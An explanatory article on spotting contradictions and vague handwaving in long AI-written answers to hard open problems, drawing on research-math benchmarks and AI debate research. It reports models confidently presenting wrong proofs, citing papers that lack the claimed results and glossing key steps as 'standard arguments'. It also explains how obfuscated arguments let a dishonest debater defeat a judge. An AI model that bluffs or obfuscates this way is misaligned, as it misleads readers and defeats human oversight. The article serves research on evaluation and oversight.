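# Detecting contradictions and vague handwaving in long AI answers to very hard open problems

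## What counts as a contradiction or as handwaving

Large language models write fluently whether or not they can answer the question. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that models tested on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad almost always claimed to have solved the problems. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe the same habit on research problems. In the First Proof benchmark, mathematicians gave ten questions from their own research to the strongest public models of the time, including GPT 5.2 Pro. For nearly all of the questions, the models produced long, well-typeset proofs that were wrong in substance.

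A reader who does not know the right answer to a problem has to judge an AI's answer by its reasoning. The two faults that matter most are contradicting itself and passing over the hard step with a general remark, which mathematicians call handwaving. Most of the measured evidence on both comes from mathematics, where experts can eventually settle whether a gap in a proof was harmless. Both terms also apply in science, philosophy and policy, but judgments about whether an answer has these faults are harder to check in those fields.

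### Problems without a known answer

An *open problem* is a question that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has answered when a model receives it. The qualification is needed because an earlier answer may have gone unnoticed. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a proof-writing system and collected 18 research projects from seven experts who knew of no proof for them. They also note that critics have called some AI solutions to problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős rediscoveries of earlier work.

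A *withheld-answer problem* is one whose answer the author or grader knows but hides from the model. Researchers use such problems as stand-ins for open ones. The First Proof questions are an example, because their authors had answers that had never appeared in public. Unlike an open problem, a withheld-answer problem has *ground truth*, an independently established answer or verdict that can be used to score a judgement.

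Expert labels can also be wrong. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked 200 model solutions to competition problems that expert annotators had labelled step by step. They changed five of the 42 "valid" solutions to "invalid". In one, an unstated step treated an upper bound as an equality, and another left out a part of the proof that takes a full page in the official solution.

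Experts have little time, so researchers often use a *model judge*, a language model that assesses an answer written by a model. A *validator* is any procedure that tries to rule out wrong answers without access to the correct one. Both can run without the correct answer, but measuring how well they work requires it. Nie and colleagues tested their validator, OSVERIFY, on 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and hid the official solutions from it. One part of OSVERIFY proposes possible errors, and another votes sixteen times on whether each one is fatal. The counts below are from a setting that rejected a solution only on a unanimous vote.

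| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong solutions | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Total | 61 | 47 | 108 |

A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the judge or validator accepts, and this run has 13. *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 48 of 61 or 79%. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that are accepted, 48 of 50 or 96%. If the same run is scored as a search for flaws, a false positive is a correct answer wrongly flagged. There are then two false positives, precision is 45 of 47, and recall is 45 of 58. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the tool was scored on accepting correct answers or on finding flaws.

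The *base rate* is the share of judged answers that are correct, here 46%. On very hard problems it may be far lower. If one answer in a hundred were correct and OSVERIFY kept the same error rates, it would accept about 23 wrong answers for every correct one.

### An invented answer

Picture a solitaire game with n numbered cards in a row, which the player has to bring into order. The player may treat any stretch of neighbouring cards as a smaller game of its own. A single card is always in order, and a longer row never needs fewer moves than a shorter one. A move that carries a card across the middle of the row, however, may push other cards back out of order. Write S(n) for the number of moves that a good player needs from the worst starting row of n cards. Is there one fixed number C such that S(n) ≤ C·n for every n? Suppose that nobody knows, and that a model replies:

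> 1. Yes. There is a constant C, independent of n, such that S(n) ≤ C·n.
> 2. It is enough to prove this when n is a power of two.
> 3. Split the row into two halves and put each half in order. This takes at most 2·S(n/2) moves.
> 4. By a standard argument, at most n further moves merge the two ordered halves into one ordered row.
> 5. Hence S(n) ≤ 2·S(n/2) + n. Repeated halving down to single cards gives S(n) ≤ C·n with C = log₂ n.
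> 6. This proves the bound for every n, so the answer to the question is yes.
> 7. The result reflects an underlying linearity of the game, which individual rows may display to a greater or lesser degree.

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other. In line 1, C does not depend on n, but in line 5 it equals log₂ n, the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is 3 for eight cards and 10 for 1,024. A reader can spot this without knowing anything about the game, as long as they know that logarithms grow. Even if every other line holds, the argument gives a bound of n·log₂ n, which outgrows every fixed multiple of n, so the question stays open.

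Line 4 is the handwave because it has the phrase "by a standard argument" in place of an actual argument that the halves can be merged in n moves, and everything after it depends on that merge. To see the flaw, a reader must know the game well enough to notice that cards crossing the middle can undo the order already achieved, so methods for merging ordinary lists may not work.

Line 2 also skips a proof, but harmlessly. Rounding n up to the next power of two gives a number less than 2n, and a longer row never needs fewer moves, so C at most doubles. Line 7 has a different fault. A row displays linearity "to a greater or lesser degree" however many moves it takes, so the sentence can't be false. A reader can spot this without any mathematics by asking which row would disprove it.

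### Contradictions and their neighbours

An answer contains an *internal contradiction* when two or more of its statements cannot all be true and the writer withdraws none of them. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that a thing cannot both have and lack the same attribute at the same time and in the same respect. The paper also distinguishes contradiction from falsehood, since a false statement can be coherent.

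*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns much the same idea into instructions for a model judge. The judge must find two passages about the same object, under the same conditions, that cannot both be true and neither of which is retracted by the end. In one of the paper's examples, a derivation finds x = 3, confirms it by substitution, and then gives 5 as the final answer. This strict definition is hard to apply. On 2,500 human-labelled answers to questions about images, the model Hy3, working from the text alone, caught 70% of the contradictions, and only about half of the answers it flagged contained one.

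Either of two small changes would remove the contradiction in the card-game answer. The model could have added an open correction after line 5, saying that line 1 was mistaken and that the argument only yields n·log₂ n. The reader would then know which statement stands. Alternatively, line 1 could have covered only rows in which no move disturbs other cards, while line 5 covered all rows. The two values of C would then rest on different assumptions and could both be right.

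Two separate answers can contradict each other even when each is consistent in itself. For example, a model asked the same question twice might give a fixed C once and log₂ n the other time. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a wider definition of contradiction that includes such cases, counting any two logically inconsistent sentences that the same model generates. Such a contradiction proves that at least one of the sentences is false, but it does not reveal a fault in the reasoning of either answer.

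People sometimes dispute whether two passages concern the same object. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (Aberdein, 2022) recounts the quarrel over Shinichi Mochizuki's 500-page claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which is about how the addition of whole numbers interacts with their prime factors. Peter Scholze complained that at the decisive point Mochizuki treats one object as equal to two different quantities, "up to some blurring". He and Jakob Stix wrote out a simplified version of the argument and found that version inconsistent. Mochizuki agreed that the theory they had refuted was absurd, but said it was not his. A journal published the proof in 2021 with the contested passage broadly unchanged, and Scholze still rejects it. In a long answer with much new notation, a reader may first have to establish whether a symbol refers to the same object in both places, which was obvious for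 C in the card game.

### Handwaving and its neighbours

*Handwaving* means using general or reassuring words to assert a step the argument needs, instead of giving a reason or a derivation. Such a step is a *load-bearing claim*, meaning the conclusion doesn't follow without it. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists handwaving among proof errors as "Vague Argument", which covers reliance on intuition, a diagram or the word "obvious". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call it *premise smuggling* when a writer presents a load-bearing claim as background knowledge, with neither proof nor citation.

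The same fault occurs outside proofs. Wang and colleagues describe "performative reasoning", which looks like analysis but adds nothing that bears on the conclusion. In their example, a model must pick the button that submits a form. It cites the interface layout and the operation path, then chooses the lower-right button without mentioning the text on it.

Wording alone is not enough to identify a handwave. In the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined, "well-known" once harmlessly described an elementary fact about function spaces, while "fundamental result" introduced a false claim on which the whole proof depended. Length is also a poor guide, since An and colleagues found that models would write "clearly" at the hard step and then prove well-established lemmas in needless detail.

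Skipping steps is normal in good mathematics. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concluded from interviews with mathematicians that they often leave gaps on purpose. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) describes these as gaps that a reader could supposedly fill with enough time and background knowledge, and adds that checking a proof means checking them. Aberdein sets out a distinction by the philosopher Don Fallis that turns on how a gap arises:

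- An *enthymematic* gap is a step that the author has worked through and leaves out because the intended readers will not miss it.
- An *untraversed* gap is a step that the author never tried to verify. Such gaps can be innocent, and Andersen's interviews suggest that in published proofs they usually are.
- An *inferential* gap is always a mistake, because the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind.

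"By a standard argument" could cover any of the three, and the phrase looks the same on the page each time.

Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* considers ways to distinguish a brief step from a gap using formal derivation, a chain of inferences by fixed logical rules. If every step without a written-out derivation is a gap, nearly all ordinary proofs are full of gaps. If a step is a gap only when no derivation of it exists, then a "proof" that jumps from the axioms straight to the prime number theorem has no gap, since a proof assistant has checked a derivation of that theorem. The remaining proposal is that a step is sound if a mathematician could *routinely* turn it into a derivation. This is closest to what defenders of the formal standard mean, but Hamami finds no precise sense for "routinely". When Hamami wrote, it was almost never routine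 to *formalise* a proof, which means rewriting the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

Researchers who have to judge proofs rely on rough working tests. Nie and colleagues tell their error-finding model to flag a missing justification if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not supply the justification by standard methods. This includes an unproved appeal to symmetry or a theorem whose conditions nobody has checked, but not omitted routine algebra. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a method that tries to supply the justification itself by expanding each step into a more detailed derivation of the same claim. It treats a step as suspect if it finds no valid expansion. This does not prove that the step is unjustified, because the method may have missed a derivation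 that exists.

Graders also differ in how much justification they require. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) lets a proof cite any theorem with a Wikipedia article, but if a model calls a step trivial after being told not to, graders must assume that it cannot derive the step. Guo and colleagues found that their model judge was stricter than human graders and could mark a proof incomplete for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof applied it correctly.

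Unlike handwaving, an honest hedge lets the reader see how far to trust a claim and why. Line 4 would have been an honest hedge if it had read, "n further moves are probably enough, since they were enough for every row of up to eight cards that I tried." With "probably" but no reason, it would still have been handwaving, only less confident.

An *admitted gap* goes further, as in "I cannot prove that n further moves are enough; what follows assumes it." The proof is still incomplete and may earn no marks, but it does not mislead the reader. The writing standard in *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a collection of methods for economic theory with language models, requires the model to separate what it has proved from what it conjectures. The model must also flag any claim the argument depends on if that claim rests on an unestablished step. In early 2025, models without such instructions rarely admitted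 gaps. *Proof or Bluff?* singles out two attempts on one problem in which OpenAI's o3 conceded that it could not give a rigorous solution.

An *untestable claim*, like line 7, is compatible with every outcome that anyone could observe or derive. An unproved claim can still be testable. Line 4 is unproved, but one pair of ordered four-card halves that needed nine moves to merge would refute it.

### What a reader can show from the text

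To show a contradiction, a reader quotes two passages and explains why they can't both be true. For the card game, the explanation is a single remark about logarithms, which holds even though nobody knows the answer to the question.

Handwaving can't be demonstrated in this way. "By a standard argument" is a failure only if the proof needs the missing argument and that argument isn't routine. Readers can usually tell from the text whether the conclusion depends on the step, but whether the step is routine depends on what experts can do, and experts differ. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors, reports disagreements during review over whether a proof has substantial gaps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) marks 17 gaps in Book III of Euclid's *Elements* but acknowledges that what counts as a gap is subjective. One of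 the 17 is a missing case in a proposition about two lines that cross inside a circle.

Readers have had time to find the cases Euclid left out, but with an open problem, perhaps nobody has ever tried to merge the two halves in n moves. Even an expert can't know whether the "standard argument" exists until someone produces it or finds a row of cards that rules it out.

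## What can be shown without knowing the answer

Lines 1 and 5 of the card-game answer contradict each other, which proves that at least one of them is false, but not which one. The contradiction also doesn't settle the original question, since a fixed C may still exist.

How much a contradiction matters depends on whether the argument relies on the contradictory statements. If it relies on both, the argument supports nothing, because in ordinary logic two contradictory premises imply every statement, including the opposite of the conclusion. If it relies on only one, the reader still has to find out whether that one is false. If it relies on neither, as when an answer gives two different dates for a theorem it mentions in passing, the contradiction doesn't affect the argument.

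An answer with no contradictions can still be false throughout. Suppose the model deletes "with C = log₂ n" from line 5 and says only that repeated halving gives S(n) ≤ C·n. This removes the contradiction but not the error, and a reader now has to redo the halving to notice that C grows with n.

A false answer in mathematics often contradicts established facts. For example, if it can be proved from the rules of the card game that no fixed C exists, then "yes" is inconsistent with those rules. But showing that inconsistency would disprove "yes" and so solve the open problem. In practice, a consistency check finds only the contradictions that are easier to find than the answer.

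### Contradictions among three or more claims

Comparing claims two at a time is the simplest way to search an answer for contradictions, but it misses some. Take the claims "A or B", "not A" and "not B". Any two of these can be true together, but all three cannot. In the card game, an answer might say on page 1 that the hardest row is either the reversed row or the row that alternates cards from the two halves, then rule out the reversed row on page 4 and the alternating one on page 9.

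Contradictions of this kind can involve any number of statements. For example, k unrelated claims and the statement "at least one of these k claims is false" cannot all be true together, but any k of these k + 1 statements can be.

Checking time grows quickly as the groups of claims get larger. An answer with 60 claims has 60·59/2 = 1,770 pairs and 60·59·58/6 = 34,220 triples. A reader who spent a minute on each would need about 30 hours for the pairs and about 570 for the triples. A checker that wrongly flagged 1% of consistent pairs would also raise about 18 false alarms in a 60-claim answer with no contradictions. Pipelines that look for contradictions in long texts therefore have to select which claims to compare.

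### Why vague answers are harder to catch

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (German original, 1934) that a claim's content lies in what it rules out. "It will rain here tomorrow" rules out a dry day, while "it will rain here tomorrow or it will not" rules out nothing and so gives no information about the weather. Popper was writing about observations, but in mathematics a claim rules out results that someone could compute or derive.

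If claim X implies a weaker claim Y, anything that contradicts Y also contradicts X, but a claim can contradict X without contradicting Y. Replacing X with Y can therefore remove a contradiction from an answer but can never add one. Leaving claims out has the same effect. Cutting an answer from 60 claims to 30 reduces the number of pairs of claims from 1,770 to 435. If one pair in a thousand conflicted, the expected number of conflicting pairs would fall from 1.8 to 0.4.

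Here are four possible answers to the card-game question:

| Answer | Contradictions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed C exists, and C = log₂ n | 1 | It refutes itself |
| S(n) ≤ 3n for every n | 0 | One row of n cards that needs more than 3n moves |
| If any two ordered halves merge in n moves, then S(n) ≤ n·log₂ n for powers of two | 0 | A mistake in the halving argument |
| The game has an underlying linearity, which rows display to a greater or lesser degree | 0 | Nothing |

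A detector that penalises only contradictions rewards vagueness, because it gives the last three answers the same score it would give a blank page.

That argument applies only if someone uses the score to train a model or to choose among its answers. Even then, the model could avoid contradictions by reasoning better instead of being vaguer, and the argument alone can't establish which it would do. Being vague is easier, though, because it takes no mathematical ability. Weakening a claim can also improve an answer. The third answer claims less than the first, but it accurately states what its reasoning supports.

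*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which human debaters argued over physics questions before human judges, with one debater defending a wrong answer. Dishonest debaters could avoid precise answers and steer away from the weak parts of their case. They could also say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning suited them. The debaters were people trying to win, so the experiments don't show that models behave this way unprompted.

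The remedy for ambiguity was cross-examination. When a model makes a statement in a debate, the organisers save a copy of the model. The opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant, without revealing which part of the argument is now in dispute. A dishonest debater then has to commit to the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can quote. In the card game, one could ask several copies of the model which standard argument is meant in line 4. Different answers would show that the phrase stood for no particular argument, though not that the merge is impossible.

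A score covering both contradictions and vagueness would have to reward content as well as penalise contradictions. It couldn't reward content alone, because on Popper's account a self-contradictory statement forbids everything and so has the most content. If the score divided contradictions by the number of claims, a model could pad its answer with safe facts, since one contradiction among 10 claims is 10% but among 60 is under 2%. It would be better to count only the claims the conclusion depends on, give a blank answer zero, and penalise an open correction or an admitted gap less than a silent one. Even then, "S(n) ≤ 3n for every n" could be a pure guess and still score well, so the score would also have to depend on whether the answer gives reasons for its claims, though an answer that met all these criteria could still be false.

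### How many accepted answers are correct

The precision of a model judge depends on three numbers. Write b for the base rate, h for the judge's recall, or hit rate, and f for its false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of N answers, b·N are correct and the judge accepts b·h·N of those. The other (1 − b)·N are wrong, and the judge accepts (1 − b)·f·N of those. Dividing the correct accepted answers by all accepted answers gives

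precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f).

If 20 of 1,000 answers to very hard problems are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones will accept 18 of the 20 correct answers and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Its precision is 18/116, or about 15.5%, so roughly five out of six accepted answers are wrong.

Even if the judge accepted every correct answer, precision would rise only to 17%. Reducing false positives helps much more, but for half of the accepted answers to be correct, the judge would have to accept fewer than 2% of wrong answers. Requiring a second judge with the same error rates to accept the answer too would raise precision to 62% if the two judges' mistakes were independent. If both judges always missed the same fluently written gaps, adding the second would not improve precision.

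The same judge is much better at ruling answers out. Of the 884 answers it rejects, only two are correct. An expert who reads only the accepted answers reads 116 instead of 1,000 and still sees 18 of the 20 correct ones. The judge's approval of any single answer still means little, because the other 98 accepted answers are wrong.

Nobody knows the base rate of correct answers to open problems. With the same judge, precision would be 69% if 20% of the answers were correct, but under 2% if 0.2% were. Researchers can measure h and f on problems whose answers are withheld, but those rates may not carry over to open problems if mistakes there are harder to see.

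### Is checking easier than solving?

Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. Even if nobody can factor a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can instantly check two proposed factors by multiplying them.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested whether this holds for language models. They needed validators for models' answers to 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange. Because those questions have no known answers, they ran the test on 500 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which do. Models from OpenAI's o3-mini up to o3 answered the questions and then judged one another's answers without seeing the solutions. As the models became more capable, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering.

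That is encouraging, but accuracy can be misleading here. If a model gets one question in ten right, a judge that rejects every answer is 90% accurate but never identifies a correct one. Exam questions also tend to have short, definite answers, while an answer to an open problem may be a twenty-page argument. The researchers warn that validators are often wrong, and they leave the final verdict to human reviewers.

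A long argument may have no check as quick as multiplying two factors. A reader can check every step, but this takes longer as the argument grows, and a single bad step may ruin it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to avoid checking every step. Two models argue for opposing answers and narrow the dispute each round to a smaller part of the argument, until what remains is simple enough for a human judge to decide without reading the whole argument. The proposal relies on the honest model being able to steer the debate to the flaw.

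### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't find the mistake in a dishonest debater's argument. In their experiments, the dishonest debater could often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, so they know it contains a mistake, but neither knows where.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime can divide the possible factors into two ranges and claim that neither range contains one. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn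 that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. They were more worried by the physics debates, on topics such as icebergs and a ball on a string, where the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims both "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, namely the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater then splits each claim again with a new unsettled statement. "A" becomes "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A", and the other claim splits in the same way. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and nobody can say which. Ten rounds of splitting, including the first, produce 1,024 claims, only one of them false. A judge who checked 60 of them at random would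 have about a 6% chance of finding the false one.

This is an extreme case of a contradiction among many claims. The 1,024 claims and the statement "F is false" cannot all be true, but any 1,024 of these 1,025 statements can be true together, so comparing claims in pairs or triples would not reveal the contradiction.

A judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest debater can then say that there is surely a mistake somewhere. One side tells the judge that the risk of a flaw is small, and the other says it is large. Almost every step the judge checks will be fine, whichever side is right. In one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, less than half of the argument came to about 30 claims, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater.

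A long AI answer to an open problem could have the same structure by accident, with one bad step among hundreds of good ones. The reader would be worse off than the debaters, who at least knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They add that experts are often justifiably confident in answers they could not support with a written argument that a layperson could check. So an answer with a gap may still rest on real knowledge, but a reader cannot tell from the text whether it does.

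### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate then moves to that subclaim, which Alice splits in turn. She earns points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his earlier one in the direction she predicted. In the last round, a human judge decides the remaining claim.

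Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is only 10 percentage points off. If she does the same in the next round, he is only about one point off, so Alice can't benefit from a flaw she can't find herself.

In the central theorem, d is the number of levels at which Alice splits claims, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors, as explained below. An honest Alice who meets the theorem's conditions can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays. If Alice gives the right answer on a share P of questions, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η shrinks as Bob uses more computation. Once η is small enough, Alice does better by being right more often. The computation Bob needs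 grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

The guarantee for an honest Alice requires her argument to be *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ·ε of being wrong. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, as many as a sixth of all the studies could be flawed before the majority disappeared, and ρ is 4. But if a proof's conclusion needs all of its 60 steps, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 60% chance that the conclusion fails, so ρ is 60.

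This removes most of the benefit for proofs. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates before the difference between honest and dishonest play appears. With eight subclaims per round and three rounds, a proof that needs every subclaim would take about 8³ = 512 debates, as many as there are smallest pieces in the whole argument. An argument with ρ = 4 would take about 64. The protocol also rejects a correct argument if Alice has no stable version of it, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

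Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she raises, which is a demanding requirement for an unsolved problem. Bob needs access to the same heuristics as Alice and at least comparable computing power. The human judge must be reliable at the last step. Even then, the theorem covers average payoffs over many questions and does not guarantee the right verdict on any one of them.

Barnes replied to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a plain-language summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving. She admired the technical work but said the protocol did not solve her original examples. A judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, but she wanted a way to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. She also pointed out that the stability condition excludes any proof in which every step has to be correct. Irving agreed that the result should not much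 change anyone's view of how serious the problem is.

An early version of the paper defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the corrected proof.

So far there is little evidence on whether the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play Alice and Bob on reading-comprehension questions. Bob's estimates did not reliably improve, and Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. The experiment did not get as far as testing obfuscated arguments, and results from such small models are weak evidence about what stronger ones could do.

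The same obstacle appears in a separate line of theory. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a single model that has to convince a checker who can consult human judgement only a few times. It cites a proof that no efficient method can work for every such task. If the result depends on every human judgement being right, the checker has to verify all of them. The paper's own methods work in special cases, such as when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. If an argument's conclusion stays correct despite errors in up to 5% of its steps, a false conclusion requires errors in more than 5%, and 60 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding one. With the obfuscated argument, 60 checks had a 6% chance of finding an error.

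Spot checks therefore work better on a scientific claim that rests on many independent studies than on a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require formal proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Neither method would suit a philosophical or policy argument that needs every one of its ten premises well, because, like a proof, it fails if any step is wrong, and its premises are rarely precise enough to formalise.

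## What expert readers found in research-level proofs

Specialists who read AI-written proofs for research questions often find the faulty step, at least when someone already has a correct proof. Most of the evidence comes from the three batches of ten questions that First Proof gave AI systems in February, June and October 2026.

Every question had a withheld answer and a known proof of at most a dozen pages. An open problem may have no short proof, or no proof at all, so the share of correct solutions in these batches is weak evidence of how often models are right on open problems. The referees' task is more relevant to open problems because, like any reader of a long AI answer, they had to decide whether a smooth passage at the hard step contained a real argument.

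### The first batch

Eleven mathematicians organised the February batch, with questions from fields as far apart as symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, posted encrypted answers and invited anyone to try the questions before the answers' release on 13 February. They set no formal grading scheme. A question can have several correct proofs, or several counterexamples, so an expert has to read each answer and judge it on its own merits.

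The organisers' trial runs, with one attempt per question, suggested that the best public models struggled with many of them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, and experts who read the proofs found two correct. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee later classified the faults in proofs from this batch.

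OpenAI's claims about the same questions changed within a week. The company ran an unreleased model on all ten and published its proofs on 14 February. According to The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that at least six of the proofs, including the one for problem 2, had a high chance of being correct. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the number to at least five and withdrew the claim about problem 2. The company changed its mind after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians analysed the proof.

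Pachocki's estimate already drew on feedback from experts, so a wrong proof had survived at least one informed reading. It was recognized as wrong only after people who knew the answer had commented, and nobody knows the answer to an open problem.

It is also unclear how much of the work the model did itself. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. The same doubt arose with other participants. According to an article from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found it hard to tell how far mathematicians had guided the models, and found some solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness". For the next batch, they decided to run the systems themselves and recruit referees.

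### The June rule for gaps

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems. Each got ten questions, 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered each question from a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times and check or combine the results. They were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and the Moonshot Harness relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. ProofCouncil lost one question to server errors, which left 39 solutions.

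About 30 specialists refereed the solutions, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. The review was double blind. Each solution carried a random animal name and went to two or three referees. The organisers asked them to give correctness the most weight. An editorial board then used the reports to give each solution one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreement concerns style | 5 |
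| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly salvage | 19 |

The first two verdicts count as a pass. Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors answered that a solution with a mathematical error or gap needs only minor revisions if the referee would trust a mathematician who knows the field to repair it without anyone reviewing the repair. A comprehensible and correct solution could not be rated below "minor revisions" for bad writing or missing citations.

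In the card-game answer, a referee would trust a colleague to fill in the reduction to powers of two without checking it. But even a referee who found the merge in line 4 plausible would want to see the proof, so the answer would need major revisions at best.

Hamami could not find a precise sense of "routinely." Under the June rule, referees instead judge how far one specialist would trust another, which they can do without writing out the missing step.

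A true claim can still leave a major gap under this rule. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 presented a claim as known, but one citation covered only a special case and another was irrelevant. The claim isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it, but agreed that a proof would take substantial work. They debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

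A different grading rule could have given a different result. In FirstProof-Eval, a test for model judges, Nie and colleagues count a missing derivation as minor, even if it is hard, when the solution states the claim, the solution gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has verified a reason why the route fails. A research proof graded "correct" may therefore be complete or may be a sketch that nobody has refuted, depending on who graded it.

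Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, and two more had a solution that needed major revisions. On problem 4, in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and Momus on one, after technical faults that its makers say corrupted the run. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven answers basically right. The possible seventh is probably the problem that ProofCouncil lost to server errors, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought it might well have solved.

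Of the 39 solutions, 17 (44%) passed. That figure depends heavily on how the organisers chose the questions. They discarded one that a model immediately reduced to a published result, and kept ten that no model solved in their preliminary tests. Those tests did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. This selection made the questions harder than a random sample of short research lemmas, but each still had a proof of at most eight pages.

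### Careful on the easy parts, vague on the hard ones

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly complained that the AI solutions tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. Some solutions asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the claimed result.

Problem 8 concerns matroids, abstract models of linear independence. It asks whether a symmetry that reverses the order of a matroid's parts extends to a larger geometric object built from the matroid. Before the test, contributors Sam Payne and Jidong Wang listed the three steps a solver would have to complete: see that the answer is yes, construct the extended map, and verify that the map is well defined. They gave a sufficiently advanced AI system a 60–70% chance on the first two and 40–50% on the verification.

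ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution was clearly written and covered easy material at length. Its most crucial step was a single vague paragraph, in which the model claimed that the result held by standard arguments and cited several important works in the field. The standard arguments were not sufficient, and the works were irrelevant to the claim. All the referees rejected the solution.

The same model failed on four other problems. According to the editors' summary, each of those solutions gave a citation where it needed its hardest argument.

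| Problem | What the proof needed | What ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 3, on weighted sums of random 0s and 1s | Two lemmas that carry the whole argument | Citations to works that contain neither |
| 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes | Essentially the whole theorem | A "quoted theorem" equivalent to the problem, credited to a paper that lacks it |
| 5, on a heat equation with random noise | A property that holds from every starting point | A misquoted result that gives it only from almost every starting point |
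| 8, on matroids | A justification of the crucial step | "Standard arguments" and irrelevant citations |
| 10, on von Neumann algebras | Proofs of the central technical lemmas | A citation with no indication of how to apply it |

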